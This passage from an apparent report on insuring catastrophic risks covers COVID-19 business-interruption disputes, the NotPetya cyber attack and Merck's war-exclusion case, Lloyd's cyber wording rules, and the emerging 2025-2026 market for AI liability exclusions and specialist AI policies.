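Many policies also excluded viruses explicitly. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, the hotel group Mandarin Oriental received about $16 million from its insurers for lost business. In 2006 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced a virus exclusion, and most insurers adopted it. Gilinsky and Orin, who are lawyers for policyholders, put the share of policies without a broad exclusion at 17% in *COVID-19 Business Interruption Decisions for Policyholders* (2023).

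Higher courts rejected most claims, whether or not the policy had a virus exclusion, because they found no physical loss. The exclusion had seemed decisive in early rulings. In November 2020 the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker showed policyholders ahead by 8 rulings to 4 where the policy had no exclusion, and insurers ahead by 16 to 3 where it had one.

In December 2024 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in favour of some 15 restaurants seeking cover for pandemic closures under Cincinnati Insurance Company policies that had no virus exclusion. The judges reasoned that "physical loss" must mean something other than damage, and that an owner might reasonably think it included losing the use of a restaurant as a restaurant. They cited a 2015 case in which a smell of cat urine made a New Hampshire home unliveable without damaging its structure. On the same day the court ruled against a clothing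 retailer whose policy excluded contamination by viruses. Carrier Management (2024) described the restaurants' victory as only the second of its kind in a state's highest court, and quoted the insurer as saying that nearly 20 such courts and all 11 federal appeals courts had ruled for insurers.

British and American courts reached opposite results mainly because the contracts differed. British policyholders won on clauses that mentioned disease or official closures, and the FCA had not claimed that ordinary property-damage cover would pay. The British result also depended on a broad approach to causation, without which a clause about local disease would have covered very little of the loss from a national lockdown.

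### 150 years of premiums

If every closed business had been covered, insurers could not have paid the claims. The Geneva Association (2020), an insurers' think tank, studied this with the University of St. Gallen, using a projection that the pandemic and the response to it would reduce world output by about $4.5 trillion in 2020. Property and casualty insurers, which cover everything except life and health, collected about $1.6 trillion in premiums a year, including only about $30 billion for business interruption cover.

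Insurance Journal's *It Would Take P/C Insurers 150 Years to Pay COVID-19 Business Interruption* (2020) compares $4.5 trillion in lost output with $30 billion a year in business interruption premiums, which would take 150 years to match the loss. Premiums for all property and casualty insurance would take almost three years, even if insurers paid no other claims. Interruption policies would cover less than 1% of the output lost in 2020, according to a Geneva Association estimate reported by Asia Insurance Review.

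The comparison exaggerates what insurers would have owed, because lost output includes the losses of firms that never closed and of public services that do not buy interruption cover, and because policies have limits. Even if valid claims had come to only a quarter of lost output, they would have used up more than 37 years of premiums. The association represents insurers, who had an interest in showing that they could not pay, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

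If a pandemic with losses equal to 150 years of interruption premiums happened once a century, its expected cost would be $45 billion a year, or one and a half times the present premium. As with the houses on the coast, the larger expense is the reserve. At the same 8% return, keeping $4.5 trillion ready would cost $360 billion a year. The total premium would then be $405 billion a year, over 13 times what businesses now pay for interruption cover. The world's reinsurers have less than a sixth of that reserve. A government that could borrow after the event would need to charge only the $45 billion.

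Insurers cannot spread the risk across countries, since the virus reached nearly all of them within weeks. The association concluded that insurers alone cannot cover business interruption in a pandemic.

### Why life insurers coped

The Geneva Association's *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020) found that life and health risks in a pandemic like COVID-19 are insurable. Life insurers pay claims every year, and a pandemic increases the number. Deaths in the United States rose by about 18% in 2020, so an insurer expecting 10,000 death claims would have received roughly 11,800 if deaths among its customers had risen by the same proportion. The insurer of the 10,000 restaurants would have received 10,000 claims instead of about 100.

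Life insurers had also planned for a pandemic. Trout notes that they use epidemiological models and records of past epidemics, and that the European Union's solvency rules require them to hold capital against a pandemic. The requirement is based on an extra 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people within a year. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life insurance than parents of young children, and insurers that sell pensions save money when pensioners die early. A disease that mainly killed young adults, like the influenza of 1918, would cost life insurers much more.

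Interruption insurers had not priced the closures. Trout counts these losses among the "unknown unknowns" and says many insurers wrongly believed they had excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers were also surprised, because criminals took advantage of the sudden move to working from home. But "unknown unknowns" doesn't describe the whole industry's position, since American insurers had been excluding viruses since 2006. They knew a pandemic could cause interruption claims, even if few people imagined governments would close most of the economy for months. The British insurers who lost the test case had failed to include a similar limit in their policies.

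### Losses that governments ordered

An underwriter pricing closure cover has to predict political decisions as well as disease. Two countries with similar infection rates may close businesses for very different periods, and one may close restaurants but not shops. The epidemics of the previous century included almost no general lockdowns from which to estimate their frequency or length. A virus also spreads unevenly from town to town, but a national order removes much of this variation between businesses by closing every restaurant on the same evening, including those in places with hardly any cases.

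It is less clear how much of the loss the orders caused. The economists Goolsbee and Syverson used phone-location data to compare visits to 2.25 million American businesses in neighbouring areas that closed at different times or not at all. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, but the orders explained only 7 of those points. People mostly stayed home because they were afraid. The method may miss part of the effect, since an order in one county can alarm people in the next, and a restaurant closed by law can't serve customers who are still willing to come. Still, many businesses would have lost most of their income without any order, so a policy that paid only for official closures would have left much of their loss uncovered.

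Making private insurers pay for official closures would also let officials shift part of the cost of their decisions onto companies that had no say in them. In spring 2020, legislators in several American states proposed bills that would have made insurers pay interruption claims despite the exclusions in their policies. Insurers warned that the bills would bankrupt them and rewrite contracts retroactively. None of the bills passed. A government that insures closures itself has to weigh their cost when deciding how long to keep businesses shut, although it may also be tempted to reopen too early to save money.

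### Policies that hardly anyone bought

In 2018 the broker Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re, working with the epidemic-modelling company Metabiota, launched a policy that covered business losses from an outbreak without requiring physical damage. They aimed it at hotels, airlines and other exposed businesses, but hardly any had bought it by the time COVID-19 appeared.

The best-known buyer of pandemic cover was the All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships. According to press reports, it added pandemic cover to its cancellation insurance after SARS and paid about $2 million a year for 17 years, or $34 million in total. It received about $142 million when it cancelled the 2020 tournament. Premiums would have taken 71 years to match that payout, so after allowing for its costs, the insurer was charging as if a cancellation would happen less than once in 71 years. The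 club could not buy similar cover for the next tournament.

Event organisers were more likely than restaurants to buy pandemic cover. A tennis tournament has one date, so a short outbreak could wipe out a year's income, and lenders and broadcasters expect organisers to have cancellation insurance anyway. For a hotel chain, pandemic cover was a new and visible expense, and no pandemic had closed Western hotels in living memory. Premiums also had to cover the cost of holding capital that might go unused for decades. Low sales are therefore weak evidence that firms were careless.

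Insurers could pay Wimbledon when its 2020 tournament was cancelled because few others had pandemic cover. If most of the world's large companies had tried to buy such cover, reinsurers would have run out of capacity long before insuring them all.

In 2017 the World Bank arranged up to $425 million of pandemic cover for poor countries, mostly by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. The cover would pay out only once an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks, spread to several countries and caused a minimum number of deaths. The bonds and related contracts paid about $196 million in April 2020, when COVID-19 had already reached almost every country. Strict terms protect investors from disputes, but these delayed the money until it was too late to prevent a pandemic.

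### Proposals for public schemes

Insurers and governments began designing public schemes while the first lockdowns were still in force. The Geneva Association distinguished four types, in which the state sells insurance directly, reinsures private insurers, runs a social insurance scheme, or pays businesses after the event.

In May 2020 the American congresswoman Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on the terrorism programme. Insurers that chose to join would have had to offer interruption cover for pandemics. Once claims passed $250 million, the federal government would have paid 95% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to $750 billion a year in total. The broker Marsh and groups representing insurance buyers supported the bill.

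The insurers' trade associations opposed the plan for insurers to bear 5% of the losses, because even that share of a very large loss could ruin companies that had all been hit at once. On a loss of $750 billion, 5% is $37.5 billion, which is more than insurers worldwide collect in interruption premiums in a year. The associations proposed that businesses buy cover from the federal government instead, with insurers only selling the policies. This cover would have replaced up to 80% of payroll and some other expenses for three months, starting automatically when the president declared a viral emergency. The insurer Chubb suggested a compromise in which the industry would carry a small share of the risk and increase it over time.

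The French insurers' federation proposed adding a compulsory charge to property policies. Insurers and the state would have shared the cost of lump-sum payments to small businesses that the authorities had closed. France already funded terrorism cover in a similar way. The finance ministry dropped the plan at the end of 2020 after finding that businesses did not want another compulsory charge in a recession. In Britain, a group led by Stephen Catlin, a veteran of the Lloyd's insurance market, proposed a pandemic version of Pool Re, and German insurers asked for a joint fund with the state, but neither government adopted the idea.

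Maloney introduced a revised bill in 2021, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. By 2026 no large economy had adopted a permanent scheme. Any scheme had to be either compulsory, charging firms that thought they didn't need cover, or voluntary, attracting mainly the most exposed firms. Interest also faded as vaccines allowed businesses to reopen. Unlike developers in 2002, who could not borrow without terrorism cover, most firms could get loans without pandemic insurance, so banks put little pressure on governments to provide it.

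Britain created two temporary schemes for industries that could not restart without cover. From July 2020, a £500 million fund compensated film and television producers for interruptions caused by COVID-19. For a year from September 2021, the government also reinsured live events, at a premium of 5% of the insured costs. The events scheme paid only if an official order made the event illegal, so an organiser whose audience stayed away got nothing.

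### Wage support and loans

Most governments used public money to support businesses and workers. Britain's furlough scheme covered 80% of the wages of employees whom firms kept on without work, up to £2,500 a month each. It supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion before it ended in September 2021, roughly 40 times what insurers had paid out, according to the FCA's figures. The government also guaranteed loans to small businesses. Germany expanded an existing scheme that tops up the pay of workers on reduced hours. The United States lent businesses about $800 billion through its Paycheck Protection Program and cancelled most of the loans, on condition that firms had spent the money mainly on wages.

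Government payments to businesses during the pandemic needed no premium, reserve or policy wording, and reached many businesses within weeks. Governments all had to borrow at once, but investors still lent to rich countries at very low interest rates, partly because central banks were buying their bonds. Poorer countries could not borrow as much, so their businesses received less.

The fast payments were poorly targeted, because officials had no underwriting records of who was exposed. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the American programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. An interruption insurer would have asked each firm for accounts and paid for its proven loss, which is fairer but much slower. Most accepted claims in Britain were settled by March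 2023, but over 54% of the COVID-19 interruption claims brought in court were still in dispute on 11 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown, according to data from the litigation-analytics company Solomonic cited in Wakefield (2026).

One of those disputes was over who should benefit from the public money. Insurers had deducted furlough payments from what they owed, and the barristers' chambers 7KBW put the deductions at about £1 billion. Hotels, racecourses and other businesses objected that Parliament had meant to help them, not their insurers. They lost in April 2026, when the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe* (2026) that furlough had reduced their wage costs and that the policies required them to give credit for such savings. The businesses had argued that the insured event did not cause the saving,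 because they would have received furlough money even without a case of COVID-19 near their premises. But they had won cover because the court had rejected that kind of argument from the insurers, and the judges said they could not now rely on it themselves.

The judges also reasoned that, without the scheme, the firms would have dismissed staff and claimed less. That is plausible, but taxpayers still paid wages that some insurers would otherwise have had to cover. The state received no premium for this and had no contract with the insurers.

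Emergency payments also weaken demand for insurance before the next pandemic, because businesses can expect to receive similar help for free. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the reasons firms take too little care, since a business that expects a bailout has less to lose. A hotel chain that received wage support in 2020 has good reason to expect it again, and a government would find it hard to refuse when millions of jobs were at risk.

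## Cyber attacks: silent cover and war exclusions

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on computers and from some computer failures, including the cost of restoring data, lost income and claims from customers whose details leaked. Many firms also had cover that their insurers had never planned to give, because an older policy might neither include nor exclude losses from malicious software. Insurers call this silent cover, and they rarely charged for it. A single attack in June 2017 showed how much it could cost them.

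### NotPetya

Companies doing business in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. By April 2017 hackers had broken into its developer's systems and could hide their own code in the program's updates. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, a program that encrypted a computer's data and left the machine unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid, but most could not recover their files.

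The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that automatically checked for M.E.Doc updates. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. The attack disrupted the company's factories, research and sales, and Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion.

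NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. An insurer can limit its losses from a storm by covering fewer houses on one coast, but NotPetya's victims had no location in common. Trout puts the total insured loss at about $3 billion. WannaCry, another fast-spreading attack a month earlier, had cost insurers only about $60 million.

### Merck's claim

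Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of damage they do not exclude. Together they would pay up to $1.75 billion after Merck bore the first $150 million. They counted the corruption of data or software as physical damage, so they clearly covered some cyber attacks, but they did not specify what would happen if a foreign government was behind one.

The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Merck disputed this and sued in August 2018.

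The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He reasoned that insurers knew attacks by states were becoming more common, yet had kept virtually the same wording for many years. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

Eight insurers appealed over $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover. They argued that "hostile" included any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the appeal judges rejected this reading because courts interpret exclusions narrowly. In one precedent, another court had refused to apply a war exclusion to a Pan American airliner that hijackers had blown up. The judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to other civilians, so they did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. They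 also declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion would cover.

They also quoted an earlier New Jersey decision explaining that war exclusions exist because insurers base their premiums on civilian experience, which is no guide to wartime losses. Merck's insurers had a similar problem with NotPetya, since they could not have predicted it from the record of fires and storms. However, the court had to enforce the policies as written, whatever the insurers had assumed when setting premiums.

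*After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (K&L Gates, 2023) called this the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyber attack. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to review it, but Merck and the insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing (Gallin, 2024, *Merck reaches settlement with insurers over $1.4bn NotPetya cyber attack*). The terms are confidential. The insurer Zurich had settled a similar dispute with the food company Mondelez in October 2022. After these settlements, the two Merck rulings were the only case law on the question, according to the insurance-data company Zywave.

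### The wording rules at Lloyd's

By then insurers had begun to rewrite their policies. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the finances of British insurers, told them to plan how to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of underwriters called syndicates sell insurance, went further that July. Its *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (2019) required every policy to expressly include or exclude cyber losses, whether caused by an attack or an accident. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to liability policies and reinsurance in later phases. Leung and colleagues see a similar ambiguity in how older policies treat losses caused by AI.

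The rule ended much of the silent cover, but a specialist cyber insurer could still face thousands of claims from one attack. In August 2022 Lloyd's therefore told syndicates to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from their stand-alone cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) explains that the most common clause leaves many such attacks covered. That clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from January 2023 and excludes three kinds of loss:

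1. losses from a war, meaning an armed conflict that involves physical force;
2. losses from a state's cyber operation carried out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one;
3. losses from a state's cyber operation that has "a major detrimental impact" on another state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the disruption of essential services such as banks, hospitals or utilities.

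The third exclusion does not apply to computers outside the badly affected country. If Merck had held such a policy in 2017, and its insurers could have proved that Russia was responsible and that Ukraine had suffered a major detrimental impact, Merck would have lost its cover for the server in Ukraine but not for its computers in New Jersey. However, Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. If NotPetya was part of that war, the second exclusion would have removed the cover everywhere. Cover for the New Jersey computers would therefore have depended on what Russia was trying to achieve.

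### Proving who carried out an attack

The insurer also has to prove that a state was responsible. The clause requires both sides to consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected computers are. But attackers route their work through other people's machines and copy one another's code, and NotPetya looked like ordinary extortion. Some criminals work for a government only part of the time, and the insurer must show that they were acting under its direction or control during the attack.

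As with terrorism, the best evidence is often secret. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. A hospital that has to rebuild its systems needs the insurance money much sooner. Governments may also accuse a rival, or avoid accusing an ally, for diplomatic reasons. The clause doesn't make an official accusation binding, so a court might still have to weigh conflicting expert testimony. Some observers therefore expected the rules to cause more disputes, according to *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022).

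According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some syndicates also complained that the rules made them uncompetitive because rivals outside Lloyd's did not have to follow them. Lloyd's nevertheless tightened the rules in May 2024. Its *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorted the clauses in use into seven types and, from July, banned new cyber policies that lacked an approved clause. From 2025, syndicates that wanted to cover cyber attacks in a conventional war had to do so expressly, for example by selling a separate product. The Lloyd's Market Association classifies clauses for syndicates but does not advise on whether they will work as exclusions.

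Even a clause that works in court would solve only part of the insurers' problem. They mainly fear a single event that hits thousands of customers. Lloyd's accepts that states are not the only source of such events and that some state-backed attacks are less widespread. A criminal's malware or a faulty software update could do as much damage without triggering a war exclusion.

### Loss ratios from 2017 to 2025

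Trout argues that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. His main evidence is their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums and which insurers typically aim to keep between 40% and 60%. In 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, American cyber insurers had a ratio of 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Even among the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about the worst 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

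The 2017 figure covers only cyber insurance, but Merck's claim, equal to nearly half of the $3 billion, went to property insurers. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether insurers had priced in the risk of an attack like NotPetya.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware attacks multiplied. Trout blames the pandemic's sudden shift to home working, which insurers had not foreseen. That is generous to the insurers, because cyber insurers need to price changes that make many customers vulnerable at once. Insurers quickly raised their premiums, which they could do because policies usually last only a year. Loss ratios later returned to earlier levels, but an insurer can correct its prices this way only if it survives the losses.

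In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and premiums did not rise substantially. The failure showed how many firms depend on one supplier. It was a mild test for insurers, though, because it destroyed no data and many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours.

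American cyber insurers collected about $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), a summary of the annual report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators. Their loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, still within the usual target. But the number of claims rose 20%, and by early 2026 prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. Loss ratios ranged from under 4% at Starr to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway.

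Insurers can have low loss ratios without having estimated the risk correctly. Trout himself notes that their profits also depend on extensive exclusions and on sublimits, which are lower maximum payments for particular kinds of loss. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of the power grid or the internet. An insurer with these terms could badly underestimate the chance of a nationwide attack and still make money, because it would owe little if one happened.

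Limiting cover in this way is legitimate, and the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses showed that low limits can restore the benefits of pooling. The record since 2017 is therefore good evidence that insurers can price ordinary attacks and moderate shared failures, but poor evidence about the largest events, where victims would bear most of the cost. Hinton cites a study by international supervisors that found insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents.

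### Estimates of a systemic event

Researchers have tried to estimate the cost of an attack that disables a large part of an economy. Trout collected most of the estimates below. The figure for an email attack comes from Insurance Journal (2019).

| Year | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Economic losses in the United States over five years, after an attack on the power grid | $1,024 billion |
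| 2018 | Losses in the world's financial sector, once in 100 years | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Economic damage worldwide from malicious email | $85–193 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses in the United States, selected scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses in the United States over five years, selected scenarios | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | Insured losses in the United States, once in 250 years | $30 billion |

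Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The trillion-dollar figures include five years of slower growth, so the 2023 estimate of $1.1 trillion averages $220 billion a year. They also include uninsured losses. Most cyber losses are uninsured, so it is unsurprising that the $30 billion insured estimate is less than 3% of the $1.1 trillion economic estimate.

The methods differ too. A once-in-250-years figure comes with a probability, which insurers need to set a price. A scenario shows how bad one chosen attack could be, but not how often to expect it. Trout thinks the estimates might differ by no more than a factor of ten after allowing for these differences. That would still leave an insurer very unsure how much capital to hold, and the models are untested because no attack on this scale has happened yet.

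The industry could manage the estimated insured loss of $30 billion, largely because insurers have accepted so little of the systemic risk. That loss equals just over three years of American cyber premiums, while a loss of $1.1 trillion would equal about 116 years of premiums. If a $30 billion loss happened once in 250 years, it would cost $120 million a year on average. Holding $30 billion in capital at the 8% return used earlier would cost about $2.4 billion a year, or a quarter of current premiums, and less if reinsurers also used the capital to back other risks.

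### Proposals for a public backstop

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the American terrorism programme applies to stand-alone cyber policies. But the government pays only for attacks it certifies as terrorism, which must aim to coerce the public or influence the government. A criminal attack for money would not qualify, and neither would an accident like CrowdStrike's. An attack that looked like extortion, as NotPetya did, would raise the same questions about who carried it out and why.

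The 2026 bills to renew the programme left this largely unchanged. None of the amendments described in *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (Legal Newsline, 2026) concerned cyber cover. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but called cyber risk unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

In Britain, Pool Re has covered physical damage from terrorist cyber attacks since 2018, but it does not cover ordinary ransomware. When an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company and its suppliers. The guarantee, like wage support during the pandemic, required no premium in advance, so it may have given other manufacturers a reason to expect the same help.

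A backstop that only reimbursed insurers for very large claims would achieve little, because their policies already exclude many of the worst events. Governments would also have to require insurers to offer cover for those events, as Congress did for terrorism. The market for ordinary cyber cover needs less support, since falling prices suggest that insurers have plenty of capacity. The argument for a backstop is stronger for the losses that insurers exclude, although public cover could weaken the incentives of firms and software makers to prevent those losses.

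### AI systems that find software flaws

Advances in AI made the worst case harder to estimate in 2026. According to Hinton's summary of the NAIC's report, an AI system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser before the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. When the flaws were disclosed, 99% had no patch. A flaw in widely used software can expose many policyholders at once, so a tool that finds such flaws quickly could make cyber losses more correlated.

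The regulators called this build-up of shared exposure the defining challenge for the market, and warned that prices did not yet reflect the growing threats. They noted that three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that each had a significant outage in 2025. The reinsurer Swiss Re, with the London School of Economics, has warned that one failure could affect many of an insurer's customers. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, kept a stable outlook for cyber insurance but said that falling prices and rising losses could test whether premiums were adequate. The eight quarters of falling prices ended in March, before the Mythos announcement, so they don't show how insurers responded to it.

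Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws before attackers do. In June the White House ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. Participation is voluntary, and FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner objected that this would put the banking system at risk. A patch helps only if firms install it before attackers exploit the flaw. CrowdStrike estimates that the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours. The telecoms company Verizon found that firms had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the American government's list of those already being exploited, down from 38%.

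## AI losses in the insurance market of 2025 and 2026

AI losses, much like cyber losses before them, entered the insurance market through "silent cover", meaning older policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded them. Insurers have reacted sooner to AI losses than they did to cyber losses. Since 2025 some have filed exclusions with American regulators, and a few companies now sell policies for AI failures. Most people who describe this market also earn money from it, which matters when judging their claims.

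### Silent cover for AI

In 2024 criminals used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. A company that lost money this way might claim under its crime policy, its cyber policy or both. But Leung and colleagues found it unclear whether crime policies treat AI-generated content as a "direct" communication. One insurer sells a deepfake add-on that pays for the response to the fraud, but coverage of the stolen money may still depend on the wording of the crime policy.

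PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent cover and largely unpriced. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, attributes the same figure to the broker Aon. The two estimates are probably not independent, because three Aon employees co-wrote AIUC's report (Trout et al.). AIUC sells AI policies and Aon arranges insurance for clients, so both benefit if companies worry about gaps in their cover. PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

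The 90% figure is plausible because few companies have bought AI policies, but the claim that the risk is unpriced is more doubtful. If a law firm's AI tool invents a court case, the firm's professional liability insurer faces the same kind of claim as it would for a junior lawyer's mistake, and the premium already allows for mistakes. The premium would be too low if AI made mistakes more common or led many firms to make the same one at once.

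### Exclusions

Most American businesses rely on commercial general liability insurance when a member of the public sues them over an injury, damaged property or a harm such as defamation. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The National Law Review sets out what each one removes:

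- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy claims.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer that a ladder can carry 150 kilograms when its limit is 100, and the customer falls. The shop's general liability policy would normally pay. If the insurer had added the CG 40 47 exclusion, it could refuse because the injury arose out of generative AI. It might refuse even if the ladder was also cracked. According to another National Law Review article, "arising out of" often has a broader meaning than business people expect, and AI need not always be the only cause.

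The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, such as managing a pension plan. It could apply to almost any claim involving the use, development or failure of AI. Berkley also filed a separate exclusion for general liability and other types of insurance. AIG, Great American and several other insurers filed exclusions in 2025 and 2026, but fewer details are public.

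An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but does not have to. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, and that this is common in the industry. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. The number of insurers involved could be much smaller, since one company filing in all 49 states would add at least 49 to the total. The article, which the law firm Hunton also published, calls the rollout limited so far.

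In October Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage business of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, though he accepted that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, created some new risks. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has its own reasons to oppose exclusions, because it earns money by finding cover for clients and would have to explain to them why a claim had failed. Its threat to send clients elsewhere matters most while insurers disagree about excluding AI. After September 2001, buyers could not easily look elsewhere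 because reinsurers had all withdrawn at about the same time.

Reports from November disagree about how fast exclusions are spreading. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, says they are spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. The magazine tagged Lucas's article with the name of Testudo, which sells AI cover. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. Both accounts could be true if many insurers have permission to exclude AI but have so far used it sparingly.

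*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal" and claims that for many businesses an uninsured activity is effectively prohibited. Adoption figures do not yet support this. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. They also cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors, but leaders can worry about errors whether or not insurance covers them.

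### Specialist policies

A handful of companies sell policies written for AI failures. Several are agents that design and sell the policies, while insurers, often at Lloyd's of London, carry the risk. Three have published their maximum payouts.

| Seller | Main risk covered | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model performs worse than its supplier promised | $50 million |
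| AIUC | An AI agent makes errors, leaks data or infringes copyright | $50 million |
| Armilla | A company is liable for errors by its AI model or agent | $25 million |

Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. For example, a supplier might guarantee that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If criminals change their methods and the rate falls to 85%, the supplier pays its customers the promised compensation and Munich Re reimburses the supplier. Because the contract defines both the failure and the payment in advance, the insurer faces much less uncertainty than it would in a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager.

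Underwriters have little claims history to price the other policies, so they often test the AI system in simulations and use its error rate instead. Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters will have to keep doing this, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months and past claims soon relate to obsolete systems. Testing also gives the insurer a reason to demand improvements before it offers cover. But a simulation can only measure failures that the tester thought to include.

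Some policies exclude the harms that buyers may fear most. According to Bloomberg Law's article, some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Developers cannot fully explain large AI models, so a strict reading of the black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover. Insurers are still introducing new products. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American companies from 1 January 2027. The policy could cover agents that exceed their authority, misdirected payments and runaway charges for AI use.

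Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were building up potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion liability. It is smaller than the cover that insurers offered for each nuclear reactor in 1957, even before adjusting for inflation. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

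Lewin-Smith and the other specialists have an interest in large estimates, and the article gives no calculation to support theirs. AI companies also have ordinary liability and cyber insurance, whose total limits are not public. Still, Studer, too, complained about the shortage of capacity for AI, and one lawsuit that PYMNTS mentions already seeks more than any limit in the table. The solar company Wolf River Electric wants at least $110 million from Google, alleging that Google's AI-generated search summaries defamed it.

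### Two surveys of the market

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in the first half of 2026. They compared 55 threats, such as false statements by a chatbot and stolen data, with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Most of the threats came from catalogues that security experts maintain. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations using public documents, and AI models helped them find sources.

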